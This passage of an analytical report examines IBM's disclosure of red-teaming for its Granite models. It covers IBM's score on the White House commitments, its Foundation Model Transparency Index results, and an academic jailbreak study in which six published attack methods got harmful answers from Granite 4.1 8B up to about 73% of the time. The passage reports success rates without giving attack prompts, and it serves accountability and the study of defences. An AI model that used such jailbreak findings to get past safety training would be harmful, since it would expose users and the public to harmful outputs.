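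Seven commercial partners received Granite model files before launch, mainly so they could have the models ready on their own platforms. EY and Lockheed Martin tried Granite 4.0 on business tasks, and IBM planned to use their feedback in future updates. After release, IBM subsidised access for 66 academics at its joint laboratory with MIT and for four companies, so they could evaluate the models. Some of these users may have looked for safety problems, but IBM doesn't describe any of this work as red-teaming.

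Red Hat had the most access, including to early versions of Granite that IBM didn't offer to others. But Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary, so any red-teaming it did would count as internal.

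## Independent scoring and testing of Granite

Three academic teams have examined IBM or Granite independently of the company. Their results seem to conflict because the teams measured different things. The first, the only one to measure IBM against the 2023 commitment, gave it no points for red-teaming. The second gave IBM the highest transparency score it had ever awarded. The third attacked a recent Granite model and got harmful answers almost half the time.

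### IBM's score on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review contacted only the seven companies that signed in July, which left out IBM.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed IBM on Granite 3.0.

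IBM earned 16 of the 30 points, or 53.3%. This matched the average for all 16 companies and beat the 44.6% average of the eight that signed in September 2023. IBM scored highest in that group, one point ahead of Nvidia and Salesforce, but that lead means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

The total is also a poor guide to red-teaming, because IBM earned all its points elsewhere:

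| Commitment | IBM's points | IBM | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 2 of 4 | 50% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 0 of 2 | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
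| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

IBM received its four points for marking audio and images because Granite 3.0 produced neither, and Wang and colleagues gave full points to any company in that position. Without those indicators, IBM has 12 points out of 26, or 46%.

Three of the points IBM missed are equally unhelpful because they concern the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters much less for a company that gives its weights away, although a thief could still take them before release. Leaving out these indicators as well gives IBM 12 of 23, or 52%, close to its original score. On any of these counts, IBM is a fairly average signatory.

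IBM's score of zero for red-teaming is below average, but Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce also scored zero. Nvidia, which signed on the same day as IBM, earned two of the three possible points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned all three.

### Why IBM got no points for red-teaming

To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its own testers covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM had recruited employee volunteers to attack its models, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the volunteers covered those areas.

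To earn the point for external testing, a company had to describe what its outside testers did. IBM had disclosed that another company red-teamed Granite but had not explained how, so the researchers did not accept this as the "detailed" testing that the commitment calls for.

The third point required red-teaming in every risk area the commitment lists. IBM's technical report on Granite 3.0 includes evaluations for many kinds of risk, but Wang and colleagues judged that these evaluations were not a detailed red-teaming programme and did not cover the whole list.

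The internal score seems fair on the evidence available at the time, but the external score is more debatable. Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the external point by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. It isn't obvious that joining one event is better evidence of a detailed programme than paying a specialist company to attack a model before release. But the researchers did treat IBM and Inflection alike, giving zero to both after each had mentioned outside experts without describing their work.

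The coverage test was stricter than IBM's promise because Wang and colleagues quote the list of risk areas without IBM's qualifier about relevance. Even Google failed the test, because its red-teaming did not cover tool use. But a more lenient test probably wouldn't have helped IBM, since tool use was relevant to Granite and IBM had published no evidence of red-teaming for it.

Despite these zeros, IBM earned a point under the sixth commitment for publishing the results of adversarial testing. Only five of the 16 companies earned it. Google, Amazon and Meta missed it because they described their testing without giving results.

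IBM could earn the reporting point but miss the red-teaming points because they had different requirements. For the reporting point, a company only had to publish results from adversarial testing of its model, so scores from a fixed set of hostile questions could be enough. The red-teaming points depended on who did the testing and which risks it covered. The researchers also describe the Granite 3.0 report inconsistently, crediting it with "red-teaming results" in one place and treating its contents as only evaluations in another.

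IBM did not earn a related point for reporting safety evaluations. The researchers wanted results on severe risks, and the Granite 3.0 report had none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Unpublished testing and later disclosures

Wang and colleagues accept that IBM may have done thorough red-teaming and kept it private. Even so, IBM would have broken its pledge to disclose its red-teaming procedures. The zeros are good evidence that IBM had not adequately disclosed these procedures by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about how much testing it did.

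IBM could have dealt with the problem with little effort. Wang and colleagues name eight signatories that had published material about their conduct under the commitments, and IBM is not one of them. They recommend Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each promise alongside what the company has done about it.

IBM has disclosed more since the cut-off date, which calls two of its scores into question:

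| Indicator | What IBM disclosed later | Would the zero stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | When it red-teams models, and the tool it uses | Probably, because IBM still hasn't shown that it covers national security |
| External red-teaming | The names of two paid testers and roughly what each did | Uncertain, because the description is thin |
| Coverage of risks | A list of seven risks it considers | Yes |
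| Bounty, contest or prize for reporting flaws | The HackerOne bounty | Probably not |

Limiting the bounty to invited researchers shouldn't disqualify IBM, since Anthropic earned the same point with an invitation-only programme. But the scorers also expected enough information for the public to judge a bounty's activities, and IBM has published little. Even if IBM earned the point, the scoring rules explicitly exclude bounties from external red-teaming.

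If IBM gained both doubtful points, its total would rise to 18 of 30, or 60%, but its red-teaming score would still be one out of three. The later disclosures make the zero for coverage seem more justified, because IBM's list of seven risks has no category for four of the five areas in the promise.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

IBM did far better on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average for the 13 companies was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did.

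The index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including risks and safety testing, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it.

The index and IBM's red-teaming score measure different things. On the index, a company that does modest testing and describes it fully can score higher than one that tests heavily and says little about it. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments but finished in the index's middle group, which averaged 36. More lenient judging probably doesn't explain the contrast in IBM's scores, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects.

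The method of collecting information also helped IBM. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM among seven companies that submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They could answer each question directly and publish new information, whereas the White House study relied on information companies had already made public.

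Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's report on IBM, a developer gets the point for external risk evaluation if it says it has hired nobody to do one, and the point for risk thresholds if it says it doesn't use any. In principle, a company could earn both points without testing for any risks.

IBM disclosed more than that on both questions, since it named its paid testers and its AttaQ threshold. But it earned some other points for saying that it doesn't do something. It got one for explaining that it has no scheme giving the general public free access to its hosted models. It got another on the effect of its safety training, although it said it had not measured risk before that training because the untrained model can't follow instructions, so the usual benchmarks don't suit it. The same answer earned zero on the next indicator, which had slightly different rules.

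IBM received all five points for disclosing risks and risk testing. This shows that it answered the questions, but the answers needed closer checking. The index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3, but the AttaQ results IBM supplied for the risk evaluation were for Granite 3.0 8B. The scorers also gave a point for the answer with the impossible AttaQ score of 8.15.

Stanford CRFM had missed a much larger error in the May 2024 edition. It gave IBM a point for disclosing that training Granite took 240 trillion operations, which one of the 256 chips IBM used could perform in about a second. IBM had apparently given a processing speed instead of the total number of operations.

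Still, IBM's disclosure clearly improved between the two editions. In May 2024 it missed at least 10 of the 32 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model. For example, it had not made clear whether the training data contained copyrighted material or personal information. In 2025 it earned all 34 points in the equivalent section. No company scored above 85 in 2024, so IBM's total rose by at least 10 points, while the average company score fell from 58 to about 41. The researchers changed many of the indicators between editions, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but a change of wording is unlikely to explain all of IBM's gain.

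The index has also been useful for checking the 2023 commitment. Wan and colleagues added two indicators on external risk evaluation to the 2025 edition, and IBM named Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer in its answers. Much of what the public knows about IBM's outside red-teaming comes from its response to the questionnaire.

### Outside attacks on Granite 4.1

Both scoring projects relied on documents, whereas Coalson and Hong (2026) attacked a Granite model directly in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The two Oregon State University researchers were developing a method to make models harder to jailbreak and used Granite 4.1 8B to check whether the method worked on a recent model.

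The testers took 200 harmful requests from two public collections and used a separate AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. When they made the requests directly, Granite gave a harmful answer 5.5% of the time. When they used six published attack methods, the average success rate was 46.0%.

The average covers a wide range. Three methods succeeded between 70.0% and 73.5% of the time, and the others succeeded 40.0%, 17.3% and 3.8% of the time. Granite is therefore fairly resistant to some attacks and very weak against others. An attacker can pick the method that works best, so the higher figures matter more for security than the average.

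The most successful method doesn't need access to the model's internals. The next two do, and anyone who downloads Granite has that access.

Coalson and Hong ran the same six attacks on five other models, before applying any extra defences:

| Model | Harmful answers with no attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5% | 28.5% |
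| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 40.9% |
| **Granite 4.1 8B** | **5.5%** | **46.0%** |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 47.5% |

Attacks on Granite succeeded at the second-highest rate among the models tested, and even without an attack it gave harmful answers more often than any other model. This is a poor result for a 2026 model, since all the others are older. Llama 3 8B is about the same size and was far more resistant.

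The figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers tried one method on only 50 requests to Granite, so its 70% success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%. The AI judge will also have made some mistakes. The researchers had a reason to prefer a weak starting model, because it makes their defence look more impressive. But they used standard attacks and treated the models in much the same way, so it's hard to see how this incentive could have produced most of the result.

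The weakness also seems fixable in a model of Granite's size. After Coalson and Hong trained Granite further with their method, the average attack success rate fell to 1.9%. The model's general accuracy stayed at 66.7%, and it became slightly more willing to answer harmless questions. Another team's method cut the attack success rate to 0.7%, but the resulting model refused many more harmless requests.

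All six methods were public before IBM released Granite 4.1, and a competent red team would probably have tried at least some of them. Either IBM's testers missed these weaknesses, or IBM knew about them and relied on customers to use Granite Guardian. The results therefore don't prove that IBM failed to red-team the model. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if IBM published its red-teaming results for Granite 4.1.

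The findings may not apply to Granite 4.2, which reasons step by step before it answers. Coalson and Hong tested only models that were not trained to reason this way, and they warn that their method may not carry over to models that were.

### Why the 46.0% and IBM's 0.03% are not comparable

IBM claims that only 0.03% of attacks succeed, about 1/1,500 of the rate Coalson and Hong measured, but both figures could be correct. The main difference is that IBM's figure is for Granite with Granite Guardian, while the researchers attacked Granite alone. If the attacks had been the same, Guardian would have had to stop all but about 1 in 1,500 of those that got past Granite. That would be remarkable for a filter, so the attacks or the scoring probably differed as well.

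The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three downloadable models and judged the answers in several ways. One kind of attack had a 96.0% success rate when they searched the answers for certain keywords, but only 2.7% when an AI judge followed more detailed instructions. Two of the attacks also swapped places in the ranking when the researchers changed how many attempts each attack got and how they arranged them.

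Even two versions of the same test may not be comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across the AI systems in the test. That increase of 7.57 percentage points is much smaller than the 19.8 points in the previous version, but the benchmark's developers warn against treating this as proof that AI has become safer, because they had changed the systems, prompts, attacks and judges. The same caution applies to comparing either number with the much larger increase of 40.5 points that Coalson and Hong found for Granite.

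A fair test of IBM's claim would run the same six attacks on Granite 4.1 with Guardian switched on, using the same requests and judge. An outside team could do this without IBM's help, and the results would give watsonx customers who use Guardian a better idea of their own risk.
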